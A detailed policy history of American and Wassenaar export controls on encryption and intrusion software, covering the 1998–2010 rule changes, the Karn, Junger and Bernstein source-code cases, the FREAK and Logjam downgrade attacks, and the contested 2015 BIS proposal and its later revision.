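Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also revised their common control lists in December 1998. Until then, a general note had exempted mass-market software, meaning software on open sale to the public, however strong its encryption. A new Cryptography Note exempted mass-market hardware and software only up to 64 bits and left each country to review anything stronger under its own rules. This loosened the limit for American exporters, who had been held to 56 bits, but imposed a new limit on software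 in countries that had followed the general note.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's code-breaking machine would have taken about six and a half years to try every 64-bit key, compared with nine days for every 56-bit key. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement later lifted the 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption, and the United States followed in June 2002 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002).

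### The January 2000 rule

The largest change came on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to any non-government customer outside the seven embargoed countries. This general permission replaced the separate categories for banks, hospitals and shops. Exporters still had to submit each new product for review, but they could start selling to non-government customers after 30 days unless officials told them otherwise.

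Retail products could go to governments too. Retail status depended mainly on how a company sold its product. The product had to be generally available to the public, for example through shops or in large volumes by mail order or online. It also had to work without substantial support from the supplier, and its encryption had to be hard for users to change and not customised for a particular buyer. Operating systems, small-office routers and free downloads qualified, while high-end routers did not.

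It also reversed the old priorities. The NSA had worried most about encryption built into every office program, and those programs were now among the easiest to export. Officials reserved their scrutiny for specialised network equipment and sales to foreign governments.

The end-user test was awkward to apply to downloads. A company offering non-retail encryption online had to check the address of each foreign computer that requested it and refuse any address ending in ".gov", ".gouv" or ".mil". The person downloading the software also had to confirm that it was not for government use. An official with a private internet account could presumably have got past both checks.

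Publicly available source code received the lightest treatment. Programmers could post it online without review if they emailed the Bureau the web address or a copy, which the Bureau estimated would take five minutes. Posting the code did not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country, even if somebody there downloaded it. Programs with open sockets for encryption remained restricted, and only the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could receive them under the exception.

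In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. The main remaining question was which products should count as encryption products.

### Excluding products by their main function

By the 2000s, encryption appeared in refrigerators, games and fire alarms, which could therefore fall under the encryption entry on the control list. In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted products with "ancillary cryptography" from review and reporting but kept them on the list. Wassenaar members agreed on a fuller exclusion in December 2009, and BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) brought it into American law as Note 4.

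Note 4 excludes a product from the encryption controls if its primary function is not information security, computing, communications, networking or storing information, and its encryption only supports that primary function. BIS defined the primary function as the "obvious, or main, purpose of the item". A refrigerator that encrypts its connection to the owner's telephone qualifies, as does software for managing warehouse stock. BIS also listed robots, medical records systems and computer-aided design programs. Such products might still need a licence for other reasons, as a camera might because of its optical performance.

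This test works well when a product has one obvious purpose. Laptops and operating systems have no single purpose, so the note excludes computing itself from the exemption. General-purpose products therefore stayed under the encryption entry, even when most of their owners never thought about encryption.

The 2010 rule simplified the procedure for many of these products. Companies could register once, classify most of their own products and report them once a year, choosing each product's type from a list of 49. BIS expected to receive fewer than 100 half-yearly sales reports a year, down from 400. It still reviewed encryption components, such as chips and toolkits, and products with unpublished or non-standard methods.

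### Published code and the courts

While officials adjusted the rules for products, programmers challenged the control of source code. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon reached the internet and spread abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service opened a criminal investigation, which depended on whether making a program available on a network that foreigners could use counted as exporting it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann, so no court decided the question.

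The publication exemption covered books, so people could export source code in print. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a newer version, several thousand pages long, corrected the scanning errors and compiled a working program. The control on the electronic file delayed them by the time it took to scan and proofread the pages.

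The engineer Phil Karn tested this distinction. The State Department allowed him to export a book on cryptography that contained source code, but then refused to let him export a diskette with the same code. He sued and lost in the federal district court in Washington. The judge reasoned that the government was regulating what the diskette could do, since machine-readable code made encryption easier for foreign intelligence targets. Karn argued that the algorithms were already available abroad, but the judge treated this as a foreign policy dispute that courts should leave alone. Camp's *Code as Speech* records that after the controls moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back because the law had changed. The district court then ordered a hearing on whether the diskette and the printed code differed materially for someone trying to build a working program. According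 to the Congressional Research Service, this was still pending in January 2001.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled code.

Daniel Bernstein's case went furthest. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he sued in February 1995 over the licensing of an encryption program he had written. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* lists declarations for him by Zimmermann and Junger, and one for the government by William Crowell of the NSA.

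Bernstein argued that source code is speech, and that requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment allows only under strict conditions. The Supreme Court requires a scheme for licensing speech to limit the delay, to provide prompt review by a court, and to make the censor go to court and prove its case. Two of the three appeals judges found that export licensing met none of these requirements. They also thought that the official standard, consistency with national security and foreign policy interests, was "little better than no constraint at all". The third judge disagreed because most people use encryption code to protect their messages rather than to express ideas. The rules allowed people to print source code, which he saw as a sign that they were not aimed at speech.

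| Ruling | What the court decided | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, district court, 1996 | The diskette rule was constitutional | Sent back after the move to Commerce; hearing still pending in January 2001 |
| *Bernstein*, district court, April 1996 | Source code is speech | The first ruling to hold this; the case went on |
| *Bernstein*, district court, December 1996 | State Department licensing was an unlawful prior restraint | The government had just moved civilian encryption to Commerce |
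| *Bernstein*, district court, August 1997 | So were the Commerce rules; the judge barred their enforcement against him | On hold during the appeal |
| *Junger*, district court, 1998 | The Commerce rules were constitutional | Reversed in April 2000 |
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit panel, May 1999 | Upheld the 1997 ruling, 2–1 | Withdrawn on 30 September 1999 for rehearing by a larger panel, which never took place |
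| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, April 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code | Stands, but the court sent the challenge back to be judged against the January 2000 rule |
| *Bernstein*, district court, July 2003 | He lacked standing to challenge the new rules | Ended the case |

No appeals court ruling that export licensing of code was unconstitutional remained in force. A narrower holding survived in the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They added that national security could outweigh this protection if the government proved that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them, but they did not decide whether it had done so.

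### Why the government retreated

The government loosened the rules for banks in 1997, for insurers, hospitals and online shops in 1998, and for nearly every private customer in 2000. This order suggests that electronic commerce drove the policy, though several pressures acted at once and their effects are hard to separate. Licensing was also achieving little by then. In fiscal year 1998 the department approved 1,575 of 1,753 applications for encryption exports, worth about $2 billion, and refused 13. The controls probably stopped more exports than those 13, because the department returned another 165 applications without a decision and companies may not have sought licenses for sales they expected to lose.

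Foreign availability is a weaker explanation, at least officially. The Bureau of Export Administration cited a survey that found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries in 1997, compared with 963 American ones. It argued that American products were better on the whole and that their dominance was not seriously threatened. But it conceded that few if any customers checked the quality of encryption before buying, and that some foreign producers advertised their freedom from American controls. If buyers did not check quality, better quality gave American producers little protection. Competition mattered more clearly in 2000, when the Bureau promised to respond if the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members. The October rule followed nine months later.

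In 1999, 258 members of the House, a majority, also co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act. It would have limited most reviews to 15 days and forbidden the government to require key recovery. The administration opposed it, two House committees approved much stricter versions, and it never reached a floor vote. But five committees had reported on it by the end of July, and in September the White House announced much of what its sponsors wanted. The bill's support gave the president a good reason to act first and keep control of the details.

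The litigation explanation fits the treatment of source code best. A legal blog's post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), accuses the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The dates lend this some support. The appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) shows that the ruling put the whole scheme at risk, because the judges had declined to separate source code from other encryption products. The White House announced its new policy on 16 September, before the court had agreed to rehear the case, and the Commerce Department widened the exception for source code in the months before the final rule. In February 2000 it told Bernstein that he could post his code. McCullagh (2003) reports that the judge dismissed the suit after the government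 said it would no longer enforce parts of the rules.

The courts are probably the main reason people became free to publish code, but commercial pressure and Congress better explain why the government had already eased the controls for banks and shops. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had also given the administration a technical reason to abandon the 56-bit limit.

### The case that delay was enough

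The same history can be read as a success for the controls. Senior intelligence officials had hoped only for delay, and the National Research Council found in 1996 that the controls were achieving it. The government did not retreat until 2000, and in those four years American companies shipped weak encryption or none to most of the world.

The Commerce Department declared in 1999 that the controls were achieving their purpose, but this is weak evidence because the law required such a finding for the controls to continue. Outsiders cannot know what government agencies learned from messages that stronger software would have hidden.

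The slow spread of encryption after 2000 also makes it harder to credit the delay to the law. In 2015, fifteen years after most of the restrictions had ended, browsers still loaded most web pages without encryption. Certificates cost money, encryption slowed older servers, and many site owners saw no need for it. These obstacles would have existed in the 1990s without any export rules. The controls may still have contributed by leaving weak encryption as the normal choice in widely used software, but they were one cause among several. Key recovery, the part of the policy meant to provide lasting access, failed whether or not the controls caused the delay.

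### Export-grade encryption after the controls

The delay also caused a security problem that nobody in the 1990s debate seems to have considered. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. Programmers had added weak "export" methods, with 40-bit encryption and 512-bit keys for the initial exchange, so that exportable software could connect. After January 2000, a company could strengthen an approved product by certifying that it had changed only the key length. But nobody had to remove the old methods, and many servers continued to support them.

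In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere published FREAK, an attack on these methods. The attacker sits between a browser and a server and alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for export encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key, and a bug in software from Apple, Microsoft and the OpenSSL project led the browser to accept it even though it had not asked for one. An attacker could work out the matching secret key in several hours on rented computers for about $100, and servers often reused the same key for long enough to make this practical. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, and the researchers demonstrated the attack with the NSA's public website.

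A second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It targeted the Diffie-Hellman key exchange and did not depend on a browser bug. The server's signature did not cover the choice of key-exchange method, so an attacker could substitute the export version unnoticed. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

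These attacks also required flawed software and a flawed protocol, so the export rules were not their only cause. But without the export methods, attackers would have had no weak option to select. The victims in 2015 included Americans, whom the controls were never meant to restrict.

### What remains in force

Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List. The main entry covers products that encrypt data with keys longer than 56 bits, or that exchange keys by methods such as RSA with numbers longer than 512 bits. In the late 1990s, products up to these limits could be exported freely. Nearly every modern encryption product exceeds them, so what an exporter must do depends on the licence exceptions and exclusions.

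The primary-function test still applies, but its wording has changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved Note 4 into the main entry, which now lists the controlled products: those whose primary function is information security, communications or networking systems, and computers or products that mainly store or process information. BIS says the change did not alter the note's scope. Export Law Blog complained that the new wording would be harder to explain to clients. The blogger already had to persuade software engineers that the rules cover a program even when the operating system does the encrypting.

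Companies can now export most commercial encryption products under a licence exception or without a licence. BIS stopped requiring companies to register in 2016. In 2021 it stopped requiring email notice for public source code that uses standard cryptography. Sales to embargoed countries remain restricted, and some sensitive products still need a review or, for certain government customers, a licence. In 2010 BIS added encryption software that can attack or disrupt computer networks to these sensitive products. Exporters then needed a licence to sell it to governments outside a list of friendly countries. Wassenaar members agreed on controls for intrusion software in 2013.

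## The 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software and the failed US rule of 2015

The intrusion software controls began with reports that Western companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. A French firm, Amesys, had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's Libya with Eagle, a system for monitoring a whole country's internet traffic. In 2011 the Wall Street Journal reported that Eagle had been used against dissidents and human rights campaigners. In Bahrain, spyware called FinFisher had allegedly targeted some 77 computers, including those of prominent human rights lawyers, activists and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). Privacy International, a British charity that had fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, campaigned for controls on surveillance exports.

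France asked the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control internet monitoring systems like Eagle. The United Kingdom proposed a control on "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)" (Omanovic, 2013, *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*). Members approved both in December 2013 and called the British category "intrusion software".

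Britain had reportedly already placed FinFisher under export control in 2012 because it contained encryption, according to *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a study by the security researcher Collin Anderson for the campaign group Access. The objections to FinFisher were not about encryption, so it was lucky that the product contained it.

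The motives behind the new entries were mixed. Privacy International believed that both governments acted at least partly out of concern for human rights, although human rights are not a formal ground for a Wassenaar control. British officials mentioned human rights and national security in guidance quoted in iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's official slides, *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), the British presenter listed attacks by criminals and states, and commercial toolkits that police use lawfully. The members wrote a definition that covers software for attacking computers, a much larger category than software for spying on dissidents.

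### The definition, clause by clause

Software counts as intrusion software if it meets one condition about its design and another about what it does.

Its maker must have "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools include antivirus programs, firewalls and systems that detect intruders on a network. Protective countermeasures are techniques that keep a computer from running code it should not run. The definition gives three examples:

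- Data execution prevention marks parts of the memory as data, so that the machine refuses to run instructions stored there.
- Address space layout randomisation loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to aim.
- Sandboxing confines a program, so that it cannot reach the rest of the system.

The software must also do at least one of two things: extract or change data on a device, or modify "the standard execution path" of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The execution path is the sequence of steps the programmer intended. A document reader, for example, should open a file and display it. If the reader has a flaw (a vulnerability), an attacker can write a file that makes it run instructions hidden in the file. Code that takes advantage of a flaw in this way is called an exploit.

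The members excluded three groups of products from their definition. The first is tools that programmers use to examine software, namely debuggers, reverse engineering tools and hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one machine. The second is software that enforces copyright, and the third is software that tracks or recovers a company's equipment. The drafters evidently saw that their definition would otherwise cover some legitimate products. A program that finds a stolen laptop, for example, works much like spyware because it reports on the machine without the thief's knowledge.

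The definition covers software based on what it was designed to do and what it does. It has no end-use or end-user test, so the computer owner's consent to the intrusion makes no difference. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, pointed out in a public comment on the later American proposal that researchers usually prove a Windows program has a dangerous flaw by making it open the Windows Calculator (Bratus 2015). This harms nobody, but the program has left its standard path because its author never meant it to launch a calculator. If the demonstration also gets past a protective countermeasure, it is intrusion software under the definition.

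The French entry was much narrower. It covered only systems that could work on a network the size of a national internet backbone, analyse the content of traffic, extract and index it, search it by personal details such as names, and map a person's relationships. Because a product needed all these functions, BIS expected only five or six systems to qualify. An early analysis published by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, warned that this entry was so narrow it might miss some of the systems of most concern, and that the overly broad definitions for intrusion software could cover more products than intended.

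### Controls on the surrounding tools

The members controlled the equipment, software and knowledge used with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. The controlled items made up most of FinFisher. Governments bought FinFisher to install a program called FinSpy on someone's computer or telephone, give it orders and collect what it found. FinSpy was intrusion software, so it needed no licence under the new entries. Anderson went through the manufacturer's brochures and manuals, which activists had published, to see how the entries applied to the rest of the system.

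| Entry | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | FinFly ISP, a device inside an internet provider that inserts spyware into files as people download them |
| 4.D.4 | Software for the same four purposes | FinSpy Agent, the program from which an operator configures the spyware and reads the results |
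| 4.E.1.c | Technology for the development of intrusion software | Technical plans, or expert help with designing a system for a particular customer |

The four verbs describe the steps in using the spyware. An operator generates a copy for a particular target and delivers it, perhaps through an infected USB stick or a fake YouTube page offering an update. He then operates it from a console and communicates with it through servers that hide where the stolen data goes.

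The British presenter gave two reasons for leaving out the spyware itself. Each instance is different and so hard to describe on a list. And taking any infected computer across a border could become an export violation, so a journalist who unknowingly travelled with spyware on her laptop would be breaking the law meant to protect her. British officials told Privacy International that they also wanted researchers to be free to exchange samples of malicious software.

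The 2013 text required no licence for an exploit itself, but entry 4.E.1.c could require one for unpublished instructions for developing it. In Phil Karn's case, by contrast, officials had let the book be exported freely and controlled the diskette.

General notes to the Wassenaar lists exempted software and technology already in the public domain, basic scientific research, and software on open retail sale that buyers could install without much help. Anderson thought these notes would exempt Metasploit, an open-source program that security professionals use to test networks, but not FinFisher. FinFisher's maker sold only to governments, charged at least €1,170 for each target and provided extensive support. A 2010 order for Oman included 45 days of paid work to analyse the network, install the system and train staff.

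The retail exemption also left cheap spyware uncontrolled, including BlackShades, which cost $40 for unlimited use. Although BlackShades was less capable than FinFisher and easier to detect, attackers linked to governments had used it against dissidents.

### The American proposal

EU member states applied the new controls from the start of 2015. BIS took longer, partly because it was unsure which products the controls covered. On 20 May 2015 it published a draft rule for comment in the Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The draft copied the Wassenaar definition and entries, and required a licence to send the listed items to any country except Canada. Almost no licence exceptions applied, apart from some for US government business.

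BIS would have judged applications mainly by the customer. It would have looked favourably on sales to most foreign offices of American companies, to established business partners in a group of friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have reviewed other sales case by case, with human rights among the considerations. Applicants would have had to describe how their product worked and, if BIS asked, provide the source code for the controlled functions.

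The draft included a separate policy for products that "have or support rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities", under which BIS would refuse a licence by default. A rootkit hides deep inside an operating system, where it can conceal other software. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. BIS did not define either term.

BIS also removed the exemption for retail software. It had found that most of the affected products already fell outside the exemption because they contained encryption. Makers of encryption products could usually rely on a different licence exception, but BIS closed that one to the new items too. It planned to issue broad licences to compensate, and admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses.

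In its introduction to the draft, BIS interpreted the Wassenaar entries as covering penetration-testing products, which security firms use to find weak points in a client's network by attacking it with permission. It also interpreted the controlled technology as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Neither phrase appears in the Wassenaar text.

| | Wassenaar text | British version | BIS proposal |
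|---|---|---|---|
| Published and open-source software | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Retail software | Exempt | Exempt | Licence needed |
| Commercial penetration-testing tools | Not mentioned | Licence needed unless sold as retail software | Licence needed |
| Zero-day or rootkit capability | No special rule | No special rule | Licence presumptively refused |

### The wording applied to ordinary security work

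From June 2015, BIS published answers to frequently asked questions, many of which Bratus quoted in his comment. Readers can work out from these answers what the draft would have meant for ordinary security work.

Suppose an American company has bought Canvas, a commercial penetration-testing tool. A security administrator at its foreign subsidiary wants to run it on her 3,000 devices to find out whether attackers could use a newly disclosed flaw against them. Iván Arce, co-founder of another maker of such tools, gave Bratus this example. BIS had confirmed that there was no exception for transfers within a company, so headquarters would need a licence to send it to her. It would probably get one, but Arce expected a delay of days or weeks, during which attackers could use the flaw. Headquarters could run the test from the United States instead, but this might mean lowering the subsidiary's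 defences, and some tests would still need a licence.

The British version would have treated this case better only if Canvas counted as retail software. Anderson notes that some makers restrict who can buy their tools to prevent misuse. Those makers could lose the Wassenaar exemption, because it requires sale without restriction.

A second common task is reporting a flaw to a software company abroad. A researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German program and emails the manufacturer a proof of concept (a short exploit that demonstrates the flaw). BIS said that neither the exploit nor information about the flaw's cause or how to find it needed a licence. But the researcher might need a licence to include information on developing intrusion software, such as how to make the exploit work reliably despite the computer's defences, unless they expected somebody to publish that information.

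Bratus objected that this was the information the manufacturer needed most. A company that receives only the sample may write a patch that blocks the sample but leaves the underlying flaw open. Publishing the information does not solve the problem for systems such as a power plant's control system, whose operator may be unable to install a patch for years. The researcher could comply with the rule by sending the exploit with a description of the flaw, but he would have to judge, sentence by sentence, whether he was explaining the flaw or teaching an attack.

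BIS confirmed that the new entries included no exception from the deemed export rule. For example, a Brazilian engineer at a security company in Texas could run a finished penetration-testing tool, which is object code. But her employer would need a licence before a colleague could show her the source code or explain an unpublished method of getting past Windows defences. The employer would need no licence for a Canadian in the same job.

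Universities faced the same difficulty. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and companies often shared technical details with his group only under confidentiality agreements. Research that a university intends to publish is generally exempt, but these agreements could prevent publication.

### The objections

BIS received hundreds of comments, according to DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule commerce cybersecurity controls were years in the making* (2021). The main complaint was that broad definitions and licence requirements would discourage legitimate work, such as finding and reporting zero-day flaws.

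Bratus made the most detailed technical case. BIS had said it knew of no defensive products covered by the rule except penetration-testing tools, and he named several. One was the malware sandbox, a sealed environment in which analysts run a malicious program to observe what it does. A sandbox is built to operate intrusion software and communicate with it, which are two of the four activities listed in the Wassenaar entries. He also listed software that security courses make deliberately vulnerable for students to attack, and tools that find flaws by generating exploits automatically. Cisco had just published a tool that recovered files locked by the ransomware TeslaCrypt. The tool worked by defeating the criminals' own software, so a program designed to deliver such a tool could need a licence.

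The sandbox is his strongest example, because it fits the wording of the entry and nobody would want to control it. Others are weaker. For example, he argued that the rule covered third-party programs that update old software, because they bypass its protections to change it. But such programs would rarely be "specially designed" to evade detection or defeat the countermeasures in the definition.

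He was also right that the terms "zero-day" and "rootkit" could not reliably identify offensive tools, which is how BIS used them. Whether a flaw is a zero-day depends on who already knows about it, so the same tool might have a zero-day capability in one office but not in another. Antivirus products also use rootkit techniques to hide in the operating system and watch for intruders. BIS replied that these features were more common in offensive products, and that it would presume a delivery tool containing them to be "offensive by design". It was treating a function as evidence of purpose, even though the function was common in both offensive and defensive products.

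The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) focused on a remark by Randy Wheeler, the BIS official in charge of the proposal. She said that vulnerability research was not controlled, but that software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale would be. EFF (2015) replied that researchers use the same tools for both, and that the only difference between an academic demonstration and a zero-day for sale is the price. This is a serious problem for the rule, because a tool's maker cannot know what its customers will do with the exploits they write. But EFF overstated its case by claiming that the draft lacked Wassenaar's exemptions altogether. Published software and technology remained exempt, and the draft removed only the retail exemption.

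Four members of Congress from both parties, including Michael McCaul, chair of the House Committee on Homeland Security, wrote that the definition covered products "solely intended for research". Defense Daily reported that they said BIS had made the problem worse by drawing a misguided line between offensive and defensive tools. Cisco's policy director said it was unrealistic to expect all the resources for protecting a complex network to be in one country. The law firm Steptoe (2015) compared the proposal with the munitions rules that had damaged the American space industry.

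Human rights groups supported the aim but also wanted changes. Access, Human Rights Watch, EFF and three other signatories asked BIS to restore an exception for retail software and to create one for defensive use by non-government customers. The remaining rules would apply mostly to systems made for states. This amounted to an end-user test, which the Wassenaar definition lacked. It would have exempted nearly all the examples in Bratus's comment, but it would also have missed some private companies that spy for governments.

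### Whether research and exploit sales were outside the scope

Privacy International thought much of the alarm rested on a misreading. In May 2015 it wrote that, contrary to most reporting, the controls placed no restrictions on "research into, development, or sale of software exploits". It relied on conversations with the British officials behind the original wording and with BIS officials, who had said they did not mean to control exploits. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* had earlier reported similar assurances from people who drafted the wording.

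The text of the controls largely leaves the sale of exploits unregulated. An exploit sold alone is at most intrusion software, and no entry covers intrusion software itself. Anderson also concluded that the entries did not cover the exploit market. The French company Vupen, which sold exploits to governments, maintained that all exploits now needed licences, but it did not answer Privacy International's letters asking why. A seller might still need a licence if it included unpublished advice on adapting the exploit, or sold a toolkit that produced new ones. BIS confirmed the point about toolkits in its answers.

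The claim is weaker for research and development. Entry 4.E.1.c covers technology for the "development" of intrusion software, and the definition of intrusion software includes many exploits. Anderson reasoned that research on exploits is not development of intrusion software, because an exploit is only one ingredient of some spyware. That would be a sensible way to apply the entry, but the definition does not require a product to be complete spyware. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, also see an implicit link from intrusion software to vulnerabilities and exploits, which nobody had regulated before. BIS had included "proprietary research" in the introduction to its draft, despite what its officials said afterwards.

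By July, Privacy International had moved much closer to the critics' position. In its formal comment to BIS, it accepted that the proposed rule would require licences for people who sent a foreign company a design plan for certain exploits, firms that taught foreigners for profit how to write them, and sellers of some commercial penetration-testing tools. It asked for express protection for research and another round of consultation. It still supported the controls, but no longer relied on the drafters' intentions to protect researchers.

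The dispute also affected people who would never have faced prosecution. A small security firm deciding whether to email a foreign customer would read the regulation, and perhaps the answers on the BIS website, but it could not rely on what an official had told a charity in London.

BIS narrowed the rule in its answers, saying that the definition did not cover malicious software made only to damage or destroy systems. On that reading, a program that disabled a factory might not be intrusion software, even though one that opened a calculator could be. The exclusion made some sense for a control aimed at spying, but it was odd for one whose British sponsor had cited attacks by criminals and states.

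### Hacking Team

In July 2015, while the comment period was still open, someone published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold governments spyware similar to FinFisher. The files listed customers in about 45 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Uzbekistan. The FBI, the US Army and the Drug Enforcement Administration had also bought from the company.

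Privacy International reported, based on the files, that Hacking Team had faced no export restrictions before the new controls took effect, and that the company afterwards believed it needed an individual licence for each sale outside the Wassenaar states. The controls had therefore reached one of the two companies whose products best matched the controls' purpose, without any of the additions BIS proposed. German authorities had also received applications to export spyware.

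Italy could require a licence and still grant it, and the files were leaked too early to show which sales it would stop. If Hacking Team understood the rule correctly, it could also sell to Russia and Turkey, both on its customer list, without an individual licence. Both countries were members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but membership of an arms control group is a poor guide to how a government treats its opponents.

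The human rights groups cited the leak as proof that controls were necessary. It was good evidence for licensing companies that build complete surveillance systems for governments, but much weaker evidence for requiring licences for penetration-testing tools or research notes, since Hacking Team's business depended on secret sales to states and close support after each sale.

### The withdrawal

In late July, days after the comment period closed, Commerce Department officials said they would write a second proposal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Concerns over proposal to implement cybersecurity provisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement*. Dropping the retail restriction and the zero-day policy would have answered part of the criticism, but the entries controlling sandboxes and private explanations of exploits came from the Wassenaar text.

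Events in Japan showed that the American additions were not the only source of trouble. Hewlett-Packard, one of the world's largest computer companies, sponsored Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into common software and mobile devices to find flaws so that manufacturers can repair them. On 3 September it withdrew its sponsorship of the event in Japan because it feared it could not comply with Japan's version of the controls, even after spending more than $1 million on legal fees trying to do so.

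BIS withdrew its proposal and took the problem back to the other Wassenaar members (HSF Kramer, *Bureau of Industry and Security issues new export controls on cybersecurity items*, 2021). The members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the United States did not adopt its own version until 2021.

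## The intrusion software rules since 2016 and what they achieved

After withdrawing its proposal, the US government tried to remove the control that researchers feared most, the entry on technology for developing intrusion software. On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told companies and trade associations that the United States had asked the other Wassenaar members to delete it, according to Hall's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (2016). More than a hundred members of Congress had asked the president's national security adviser to stop the American rule. But all 41 member states had to agree to any change, and the others had already adopted the 2013 text. The members kept the entry but narrowed it.

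### What the members changed

The 2013 entries covered tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. The revised entries cover tools for its "generation, command and control or delivery". In security, command and control means directing machines that an attacker has already broken into. The new wording probably excludes the malware sandbox, Sergey Bratus's best example, because analysts use it to watch hostile code, not to direct it.

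Commercial penetration-testing tools stayed under export control because testers direct the code they plant. The British official who presented the new wording in July 2017 listed these tools as controlled in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides. His examples of uncontrolled items were malware samples, vulnerability reports sent to companies that pay for them, and open-source testing tools.

The members' own records suggest that this change was made at the 2016 meeting, although BIS and Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, date it to December 2017. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the 2016 meeting shows amended headings for both tool entries, and the British slides already contained the new words five months before the 2017 meeting. Hinck writes that the American team failed to get narrower language in December 2016, but it had apparently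 won the change to the tool entries by then, though not the one to the technology entry.

Katie Moussouris, a security consultant who took part in the talks as a technical expert, argued in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that the old text would have required licences for nearly everyone who takes down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. These people share the attackers' control software and their own analysis of it across borders while an attack is under way. She thought the paperwork could also have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, by days or weeks. Her article gives no example of such a delay, although by her own account every member except the United States had already put the 2013 controls into its law.

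In December 2017 the members excluded two activities from the technology entry, and defined both by their purpose and by the people involved:

- Vulnerability disclosure means "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with" people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". The purpose must be to resolve the vulnerability.
- Cyber incident response means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with people who have the same responsibility, so that they can deal with the incident.

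A further note preserved each government's right to check that exporters who rely on these exclusions qualify for them. Another note exempted software that delivers updates, provided it works only "with the authorization of the owner or administrator" of the receiving system (quoted in Dechert's *Export Controls*, 2017). Under the 2013 definition, the owner's consent had made no difference.

Under these exclusions, the researcher in Boston who finds a flaw in a German program can now send the manufacturer her proof of concept and a private explanation of how to make it work reliably. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that she needs no licence even if nobody ever publishes the explanation.

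The exclusions cover less if the recipient has nothing to repair. Two researchers in different countries who exchange unpublished exploit techniques out of general interest do not qualify unless they intend to publish and can rely on the basic research exemption. Hinck also noted that the members left the definition of intrusion software as broad as before, which did little to help makers of legitimate tools used for other purposes.

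Encryption law, by contrast, excludes products by features such as their primary function or their use of encryption only for authentication, as Akin Gump's *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions* shows. These features don't depend on the buyer, so a refrigerator maker, for example, has to classify its product only once. Under the intrusion software rules, an email describing an exploit technique may be uncontrolled when sent to a software company but controlled when sent to a consultant, so the sender has to judge each message.

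### The American rule as a decision procedure

BIS published its own version in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*). The Commerce Department said it wanted to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices" (quoted in the law firm Wiley's alert *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools*, 2021).

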